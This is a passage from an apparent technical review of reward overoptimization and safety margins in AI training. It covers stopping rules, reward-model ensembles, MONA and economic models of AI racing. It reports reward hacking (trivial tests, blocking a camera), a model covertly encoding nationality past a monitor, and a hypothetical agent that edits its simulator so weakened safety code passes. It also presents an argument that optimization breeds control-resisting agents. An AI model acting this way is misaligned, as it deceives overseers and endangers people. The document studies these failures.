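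(J(B) − J(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖.

Here J is the expected proxy return and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after the same removal as before. The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, which equals ‖R‖ cos α. The condition therefore reduces to cos α < sin θ, or α + θ > 90°. The path and the true reward can then be more than 90° apart if they lie on opposite sides of the proxy.

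Under the optimal-stopping corollary, the developer stops just before the first step that meets this condition. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. The worst case is taken over all true rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy. The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the corollary instead.

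### What a smaller angle buys

Suppose training follows a path of four one-unit legs in a plane, all turning the same way, and both rewards have length 1. A better reward model, or better evidence about it, lowers the bound on θ from 45° to 30°. For simplicity, the path stays the same. The lowest possible gain in true reward on each leg is cos(α + θ).

| Leg | α | Gain in proxy reward | Lowest gain in true reward, θ up to 45° | Lowest gain in true reward, θ up to 30° |
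|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50° | 0.64 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 70° | 0.34 | −0.42 | −0.17 |

With the old bound, the developer stops after leg 2 with a guaranteed true reward of 0.97. With the new bound, stopping after leg 2 guarantees 1.37, and continuing to the new stopping point after leg 3 guarantees 1.54. Stopping after leg 2 therefore achieves 70% of the possible improvement in the guarantee. It also cuts the largest possible shortfall from 0.90 to 0.50, while training through leg 3 raises it to 0.97.

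The stopping point moves in jumps. A bound of 41° would leave it at the end of leg 2, and a bound of 40° would move it to the end of leg 3. A developer who wants a fixed limit can keep using 45° in the formula regardless of new evidence.

Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a procedure in which, whenever the rule stops training, the developer collects more information about the true reward, tightens the bound on how far the proxy can differ from it, and resumes training. If the bound eventually shrinks to zero, training ends at the best policy for the true reward. Real reward models may not improve that far. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization, but that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

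### How much true reward the rule gives up

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. They drew random pairs of reward functions and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then used two methods to optimize each proxy with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. It tended to peak later when the proxy was closer to the true reward, though the correlation was weak.

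Stopping by the corollary prevented the fall every time, but it gave up a lot of true reward. The table shows how much for one of the two optimization methods. The other gave similar results.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Smallest loss in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a penalty for leaving a path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
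| Grid with rewards at the exits | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

Stopping early helped in some cases, but preventing a fall in true reward wasn't enough by itself to make the rule worthwhile. Among the cases where true reward would have fallen, the researchers' fitted line implies that stopping broke even when the fall was about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The line explains only 23% of the variation.

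The researchers acknowledge that stopping early can lose true reward and say the size of the loss somewhat surprised them. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most would keep rising. In the worked example with θ up to 45°, the rule skips leg 3, which could lower true reward by at most 0.09 but could raise it by 1.00.

They defend the rule by arguing that no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case, provided that θ is a true upper bound and the proxy's gains slow down steadily. If the gains don't slow steadily, the rule may stop training at a poor point but still prevents a fall. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. They recommend the method where preventing a fall is essential. That makes sense if any fall could be disastrous, but the rule doesn't distinguish trivial losses from catastrophic ones.

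The developer also has to estimate the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or on a comparison of the proxy with expert judgements. A commenter on their online summary, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that proxies fail because they generalize badly, not because they approximate badly. British officials once paid a bounty for dead snakes, and people responded by farming snakes. Since θ covers everything an agent could do, its correct value would have reflected snake farming. But officials who estimated θ before anyone thought of farming snakes would have got too small a value, and the rule fails when the estimate is too small.

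Another commenter doubts that reinforcement learning on language models follows this geometry. Even in the small environments, the researchers had to approximate the steepest path. The theorem is therefore more useful to a chatbot team for reasoning about the limits of training than for deciding exactly when to stop.

### Wear on the evaluation

Most teams that want to use evidence to decide when to stop training will need an independent evaluation, and its flaws should differ from the reward model's. A second AI judge is cheap, but it may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. For checking AI judges, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) favours two measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

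Judges can also be inconsistent over time. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trained image generators to show people wearing chosen clothes. In one run, the judge marked 3% of checklist items as failed when the reward peaked and 19% by the end. The paper concludes that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. A team can check whether the model got worse or the judge got harsher by having the judge rescore some saved outputs from an earlier checkpoint at each evaluation.

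An evaluation also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because choices that depend on past scores gradually fit the quirks of the test set. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), when a team scores k models on n test items, the error grows at most like √(log k / n) if the models don't depend on earlier scores, but can reach the order of √(k/n) if they do. With 10,000 items and 100 models, these come to about 0.02 and 0.10, leaving out constants.

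Choosing among checkpoints from one run is close to the milder case, because the run would have produced the same checkpoints whatever their scores. The test set becomes less useful faster when a team uses the scores to change its data, reward model or settings and then trains again. Over many such rounds, the test set stays useful longer if the team keeps its old limit instead of tracking the peak, because it then needs the evaluation mainly to confirm that the final model is acceptable, not to decide when to stop each run.

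Collecting a fresh test set each time avoids the problem but is expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a reusable test set, which works partly by returning only noisy scores. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reveals only whether a result passed. For a training run, an outside evaluator could keep the prompts and scores secret and tell the team only whether to continue. This slows overfitting to the evaluation, but it doesn't correct an evaluator whose judgement is wrong in the first place.

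### Disagreement between reward models

A team could also train several reward models and stop training the policy when their scores start to diverge. The models should score familiar answers similarly and unfamiliar ones differently, so a widening gap would suggest that the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward models' training data. The team could base the stopping threshold on how much the scores differ for the reference policy's answers, and wouldn't need new human judgements during the run.

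RLHF researchers have more often used such ensembles to change the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three earlier methods, which use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement as the reward. These methods discourage uncertain answers but don't provide a rule for when to stop training.

Stopping training when reward models disagree does not catch errors that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple case in which each of J models has a shared error with variance C and an individual error with variance U. The expected disagreement is U(J − 1)/J, while the variance of the error in the average score is C + U/J. Suppose five models start with U = 1 and C = 0, so disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance is 0.2. If optimization then finds answers for which U = 0.25 and C = 1, disagreement falls to 0.2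 while the error variance rises to 1.05. A rule that stops training when disagreement rises would miss this loss of reliability.

More sophisticated statistics can't fix this, because if every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They also cite earlier work in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

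A disagreement threshold is therefore a risky way to adjust the training limit as the data improves. Ten times as many comparisons may bring the reward models' scores closer together, so training runs longer before it reaches the threshold. But if the new comparisons also favour long answers, the models will still share the old error.

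## What the restraint costs, and the alternatives

One reason to keep the old limit on optimization when the reward model gets better is that a measured improvement won't reveal an error shared by all of the developer's reward models. Another is that some failures appear only under strong optimization. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is especially true when the optimized system starts to work against its developers.

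Limiting how hard a system optimizes makes it less capable. Some researchers think this loss is too great and that developers should instead restrict how the system plans.

### The case for keeping the margin

A tiny increase in the risk of disaster can outweigh a small average gain. In the earlier best-of-n example, moving from the fixed limit of 4 nats to the new peak at 9 nats raised true reward by 0.17 per answer. If one possible answer would do a million units of harm on the same scale, and the move raised its probability by one in six million, the added expected harm would cancel the gain. To rule out a risk that small with 95% confidence, the team would have to check about 18 million answers without finding a disaster.

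This calculation assumes that harder optimization makes disasters more likely. If a chatbot's worst answers are wrong drug doses, better training may make them rarer, and the same calculation would then favour the peak. The argument can also lead to too much caution, since a large enough imagined loss would rule out even the original 4 nats.

The team can also raise the limit later, whereas it can't undo some of the harm an agent might do. But waiting is only useful if the team learns something in the meantime, because otherwise it will face the same risk when it raises the limit.

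### If nobody can locate the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* combines several of these concerns into one argument about general-purpose AI:

1. No trained model satisfies its objective exactly, because the model is finite, its data are only a sample, and training stops short of the best solution.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developer wants.
3. If extreme gaps between proxy and goal are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, strong optimization becomes useless or harmful.
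4. Nobody can write the goal down mathematically, so nobody can know in advance which case applies or where the harm begins.
5. Strong optimization favours agents that preserve themselves and resist control, because an agent that keeps running and keeps its abilities can score higher.

The paper concludes that continued optimization could lead to an irreversible loss of control. It recommends stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or using models too limited to be optimized past a certain point.

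The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they apply equally to harmless systems. The third relies on theorems about particular families of distributions. The fourth rests on the paper's judgement, without proof, that the harmful case is a "plausible default" because the gap can grow in so many directions. The claim that nobody can locate the harm in advance is more convincing for rare, severe failures than for declines in average reward.

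The fifth step is the most contested, and the paper cites researchers who reject it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a flawed objective isn't enough to support an argument for catastrophe. The argument also has to identify the mechanism, explain how deployment would let it do serious damage, and show why safeguards would fail to contain it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* relies on the fifth step for both the mechanism and the failure of safeguards.

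Even if all five steps hold, they support having a limit but don't show where to set it. If nobody knows where harm begins, the chatbot team can't be sure that 8 nats is below that point. But if the new reward model has fewer flaws and no serious new ones, keeping the limit at 8 nats should leave at least as much margin as before.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues present a theorem about when a better objective is good enough. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward function that scores outcomes rather than actions. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

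Catastrophe here means an expected true reward below some threshold between two outcomes. In the better outcome, a robot that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes probably falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the worse one, a superintelligent robot maximizes an arbitrary reward function and might rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

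To stay above a threshold v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here u is slightly more than the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary objective. The bracket grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The quantity a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. It matters because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank many safe alternatives as well.

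Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and a is one in a million. The bracket is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Each label on a pair of answers provides at most one bit, so unlimited optimization would be just as unsafe with 300,000 comparisons as with 30,000, unless the reward model got the missing information elsewhere. Most reward models have another source, since developers build them from language models that have already learned a lot about human preferences from text.

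Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The agent earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so its code still passes. The utility could correct this flaw once it knew about it, but couldn't list every such flaw in advance.

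The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version groups similar outcomes, so that the agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues expect this to make little difference, because if one outcome in a group is unattainable, similar ones probably are too. This is the weakest point in their argument, since if some broad group, such as "the grid keeps running normally", is almost always attainable, a is close to 1 and the required information falls from 4 million bits to about 4 bits.

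The designer must also fix the reward function before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead updating the objective as people watch the agent act, or letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They don't settle when either change would prevent catastrophe. They note that today's models usually have fixed weights when people use them and don't explicitly maximize an objective, though they might behave as if they did.

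Their result in favour of limits, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is weaker than its name suggests. It proves that, with any amount of information above zero, optimizing some proxy to some level does better than an agent that knows nothing. The improvement could be tiny, the proxy need not be the one the developer has, and the proof doesn't show how to find the right level. They consider the loss of value from limiting capability serious enough to call for methods that avoid it.

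### The case against a margin

Shah and colleagues are more negative in Google DeepMind's safety plan. They consider ways to prevent a system from gaming its objective even when nobody can detect the bad behaviour during training. One is to limit how much the system optimizes while in use. They don't expect this to be worth the lost capability, because it "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". A planner that considers fewer plans, or only more ordinary ones, gets worse at every task, including the many where strong planning would have been harmless.

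This is a forecast, not an experimental result, and it applies most directly when a developer restricts a system that had no limit before. A developer who keeps an existing limit after improving the reward model loses only part of the new gain. In the earlier example, the developer still got two thirds of the gain with the limit unchanged.

Even so, a small loss of accuracy per step can add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, but at 98% it completes only 13%. If developers use such an agent for safety research, the restraint also delays work that might show when they can safely relax the restraint. However, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimizing research agents for human approval may make their errors harder to spot.

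The best objection is that a limit chosen by guesswork may give up these benefits without reducing risk. A limit on optimization mainly helps with failures that the proxy rewards but the original model rarely produces. If the proxy gives a bad answer a low score, optimization already makes that answer less likely. As Wahi's example showed, even a tight limit does little against highly rewarded bad answers that the original model already gives often.

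*MONA*, another Google DeepMind paper, adds that the right strength for a KL penalty is especially hard to judge if people can't detect the reward hacking it is meant to prevent.

### Limiting what the system can learn to plan

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) instead proposes restricting the kind of optimization. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps.

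Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces each action according to the rewards that follow it, however much later they arrive. The system can therefore learn to set up a later reward in ways that nobody understands. MONA reinforces an action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn long-term plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

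In the paper's main example, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second language model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The reward depends on the share of tests the code passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, part of that reward reinforces the tests, so the model learns to write easy tests.

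On a list-sorting problem, the trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Under MONA, the code score reinforces only the code, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same ratings and scores. Across ten runs of each, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward, but MONA produced better code according to hidden tests.

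A second experiment measured how much reward the model loses under the restriction. The model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received +1 for matching the "correct" decision and −1 otherwise, so the highest average reward it could get without using nationality was 0.4.

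MONA reached about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by covertly signaling nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that penalized any reference to nationality caught almost none of this.

In both experiments, the reward that MONA gave up came from behaviour nobody wanted, so the experiments provide little evidence about its main expected drawback, which is losing good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, on the grounds that their reward hacking is detectable and their potential for harm is limited.

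How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. The paper proves that if approval correctly predicts the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval instead predicts the reward a human expert would get by taking over after the current step, the system does at least as well as the expert. It can therefore exceed human performance, but only by choosing better individual steps.

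### Setting the horizon and the approval

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The developers want one box in the hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both. An agent that looked one step ahead and received accurate approval did the intended task. As the researchers lengthened its planning horizon, it became more likely to block the camera.

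When the approval was inaccurate, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Developers using MONA therefore still have to set a limit, measured in steps instead of nats. They also have to decide how much counts as one step, which must be too small for the system to do unacceptable harm in it. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

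Approval is just as easy to get wrong. When the researchers based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each loan summary, the hidden use of nationality returned, because the model had learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. Basing approval on real outcomes gives the overseer better information, but it also restores the system's incentive to manipulate those outcomes.

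Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in the grid experiment with a learned one. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict unintended behaviour, and used the difference between their outputs as approval.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
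| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The third row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The result shows that a poor overseer can make MONA useless, but not that MONA stays safe with a realistic one.

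### Both limits on one task

The test-writing task shows how the two approaches differ.

| | KL budget or early stopping | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | Large changes from the original model, good or bad | Reinforcing tests because they make the code score higher |
| What it costs | Some improvement in both tests and code | Useful tests whose value the overseer can't foresee, and the work of judging each step |
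| Easy tests | Still possible if the original model writes them often enough | Bring no benefit unless the overseer prefers them |
| Code that simply lists the expected answers | Less likely if the original model rarely writes it | Still earns a full score |

If the model originally wrote trivial tests once in 1,000 attempts, an 8-nat KL budget would still allow it to write them every time. MONA removes the incentive whatever the starting rate, but it doesn't prevent cheating that is rewarded within one step. A developer could use MONA to discourage multi-step strategies and a KL budget to slow the spread of rare single-step ones.

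Early stopping might have worked here too. After 300 to 400 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing better code, although its tests were already narrower than those of the model trained with MONA. Severe reward hacking appeared after about 500 steps. A team would have needed reliable hidden tests to know to stop before then, because the reward kept rising.

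A better reward also affects the two approaches differently. Suppose the developer improves the test rating so that easy tests get a rating of zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds this rating to the code score, and in the experiment the rating counted for only a tenth as much. Easy tests would therefore still increase the total reward if they raised the share of tests passed by more than ten percentage points. Under MONA, the code score has no influence on the tests, so the better rating would take full effect without any increase in optimization.

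### What would decide between them

The original experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, not with a carefully chosen KL budget. A fairer comparison would use the same starting model and rewards to train with several KL budgets, several MONA horizons, and combinations of the two. The people choosing the limits shouldn't see the hidden tests, because developers won't have a perfect measure of true reward either. The better method would have the higher true reward at the same rate of serious failures.

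Researchers would then study the original choice by improving the test rating and repeating the experiment with the old KL budgets and with higher ones. They could also have a separate team teach the starting model several exploits at known rates, such as once in 1,000 answers and once in 100,000. If these exploits became common before training reached the limit, the margin would offer little protection. If none became common even well beyond the limit, the margin would reduce capability without preventing these particular failures.

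Such a test could settle the question only for fairly common failures. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,000 answers from each method. For rates of 1 and 2 in a million, they would need about 23 million. A developer worried about failures that rare will have to decide partly on theoretical grounds, such as whether the harm would take several steps and whether an overseer could recognize the first one.

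## Why competition turns safety gains into performance

A developer whose reward model improves may optimize so much harder that expected harm goes up, even without competitors. A simple model shows when this happens and why a rival makes it more likely.

### When a better objective leads to more harm

Let d be the amount of optimization and B(d) the benefit the developer gets from it. Expected harm is βd^k, and the developer counts a share h of it. The coefficient β falls when the objective improves, and k is a number above 1 that determines how steeply harm grows. The developer chooses d to maximize

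B(d) − hβd^k.

At the best d, slightly more optimization would add as much harm as benefit. If B′(d) is the benefit of one more unit, this means B′(d) = khβd^(k − 1). Multiplying both sides by d/k gives

hβd^k = d · B′(d) / k.

The left side is the harm the developer counts. The right side doesn't contain β, so a better objective changes this harm only by changing d. A lower β makes more optimization worthwhile, so d rises. Harm then falls only if d · B′(d) shrinks as d grows, which means that when d doubles, the benefit of one more unit has to drop by more than half.

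In the table, k = 2, h = 1, and β falls from 1/4 to 1/8. In every row, the developer originally chose d = 2, and expected harm was 1.00.

| Benefit | New best d | Harm at the new best d | Harm if d stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: d | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic: 2 log d | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Saturating: 7.39(1 − e^(−d)) | 2.48 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

With linear benefit, halving β doubles the harm. The earlier best-of-n example had linear benefit, which is why moving to the new peak increased the shortfall. With logarithmic benefit, the developer turns the whole safety gain into performance, so harm stays the same. With saturating benefit, the developer keeps a little under half of the possible reduction in harm, but only because it is already on the flatter part of the benefit curve. Below d = 1, a better objective would have increased harm.

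By its own accounting, the developer is right to optimize harder in all three cases. With linear benefit, for example, benefit minus harm rises from 1.00 to 2.00, but only to 1.50 if d stays at 2. This accounting is wrong when other people bear much of the harm. Before the improvement, a developer that counted only a third of the harm would have chosen d = 6 instead of 2, causing total harm of 9.00 instead of 1.00.

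### What a rival adds

Now suppose benefit is logarithmic but a rival sells a similar product. Each extra unit of d also wins customers worth 1 from the rival, because buyers compare the two products. This changes d · B′(d) from a constant 2 to 2 + d, which grows with d. A better objective now increases harm, whereas without the rival it left harm unchanged.

| | Best d | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
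|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, old objective | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| No rival, new objective | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Rival, old objective | 3.24 | 2.62 | −0.27 |
| Rival, new objective | 5.46 | 3.73 | −0.34 |

The last column leaves out the value of each company's market share, which stays the same because both companies optimize equally hard. With these numbers, an improvement that would have helped either company on its own leaves both slightly worse off. Both would do better at d = 2.83, but each could then gain by optimizing harder than the other.

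### Risk compensation outside AI

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. The best-known claim comes from *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman's study of compulsory safety equipment in American cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman concluded that offsetting effects, including riskier driving, had cancelled almost all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did.

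Later studies disagree about how much drivers compensate. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, although by much less than American regulators had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that professional stock car drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. The difference fits the model above, since a racing driver gains much more from extra speed than a commuter does.

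Safety engineers have a similar idea called the law of stretched systems, which Woods and Hollnagel (2006) discuss in *Joint Cognitive Systems*. Under this law, organizations run their systems at full capacity and use any improvement to demand more work or a faster pace. A hospital that gets better patient monitors, for example, might give each nurse more patients. The law is a generalization from experience, so it doesn't predict how much of a safety gain an organization will give up.

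AI developers may compensate for safety improvements more than drivers do, because a developer measures its new reward model carefully and its users bear much of the harm, while a driver may hardly notice a better seat belt and risks their own life. But a company can write down a limit and have someone check it, which is hard to do with a driver's level of care.

### Racing for a fixed prize

Most models of AI competition are about how fast companies develop AI or how much they spend on safety, not how hard they optimize against a reward model. They are still relevant because raising the optimization limit is one way to get ahead of a rival.

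In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest c − s wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds losing.

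When teams can see each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the share of the payoff it loses when the leader wins. The second team therefore does better by cutting safety whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader has to stay at or below that level to keep its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the limit is 0.2, and at that level the leader's AI causes a disaster 80% of the time.

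More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's safety averages 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, safety is 0.50 with two and 0.20 with five. *Racing to the precipice* finds more generally that extra teams can increase the danger and that, surprisingly, information also increases it.

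The model also suggests that the effect on safety depends on the type of improvement. If a better objective halved the performance lost per unit of safety, the second team would have to cut its safety twice as far to win, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 2Δ/e without falling behind. An improvement that raised every team's capability equally would leave the lead, and therefore safety, unchanged.

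*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when computing power gets cheaper and developers can buy more of it for both performance and safety. In the model, performance grows as the b-th power of the computing power used for it. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow as the a-th power of the computing power used for safety, but fall as the θ-th power of performance. Multiplying both amounts of computing power by m therefore multiplies those odds by m^(a − θb).

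Cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than a/b, and less likely if θ is smaller. With a = b = 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.84 if θ is 1.5, and by 1.19 if θ is 0.5. A better reward model could plausibly lower θ by making high performance easier to keep safe, which would make later drops in computing costs less dangerous.

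Jensen and colleagues also find that giving one developer cheaper computing power can reduce safety if the advantage is small, because its rival neglects safety to keep up. If the advantage is large enough, the rival can't compete and the leader can spend heavily on safety. By the same logic, a reward model that put one company slightly ahead could be more dangerous than one that put it far ahead. But the prize in the researchers' model is fixed, so a secure leader has no reason to keep improving performance. They checked their claims by solving the model for many parameter values, which is weaker than a proof.

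### Pacing toward a safety threshold

Companies in a real race can watch each other and change their plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no risk while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

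Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. If both firms race instead of advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). A firm that slows to the threshold's pace while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a. Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how these rates compare with the hazard of racing, the rate at which disaster occurs.

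| Hazard of racing | Stable outcomes for firms that start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. Even when pacing is stable, firms that start far above the threshold may keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

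Safety gains can push the firms toward either pacing or racing. Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, which previously led the firms to race, now makes pacing stable and rules out unconditional racing. But if g stays at 0.5 and a technical advance lowers the hazard of racing from 1.1 to 0.4, the firms switch from pacing to racing. A reward model that makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous could therefore start a race that the danger had prevented.

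Pacing also keeps both firms right at the threshold, with no safety margin. When the threshold rises faster, both firms develop faster and turn the whole safety gain into performance. This does no harm in the model because the firms know exactly where the threshold is, but real developers can rarely locate the point at which severe failures begin.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay, so a firm that races in secret can build a lead before the rival responds. With the same a, b and g, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing with delays of up to 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. If the technology became that much less dangerous, firms would therefore have to detect cheating about seven times faster to sustain pacing.

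Information discourages cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to what they see. In the earlier result from Armstrong and colleagues, information increases danger because each team makes a single choice, so seeing a close rival only gives it a reason to cut safety.

### How much of a safety gain labs give back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the incentive to race. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the main scenario, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would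 fall to 6%.

Gan measures the incentive by how much a month's delay has to reduce cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points, made up of three parts:

- 0.25 points because labs prefer earlier profits
- 0.50 points because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates
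- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize

The prize accounts for most of the total partly because Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest for the prize strong enough to explain this. The prize's share of the difference in catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it once the labs already count all the hazard they create closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

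The model also quantifies risk compensation. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their original spending, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tested, including this one, risk compensation cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

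Labs under the common rule also speed up when safety research improves, as the model of a single developer predicts. But they start from a very low speed, and their chance of catastrophe still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. Competition is therefore not the only reason labs speed up, although it makes the remaining risk much larger.

One lab's restraint helps less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the one that the common rule would achieve.

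These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, each lab also has to choose one level of capability research for the whole period, and revenue from customers along the way is left out. A lab that could change course or earn more from reliable products might behave differently.

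### An experiment with a simulated race

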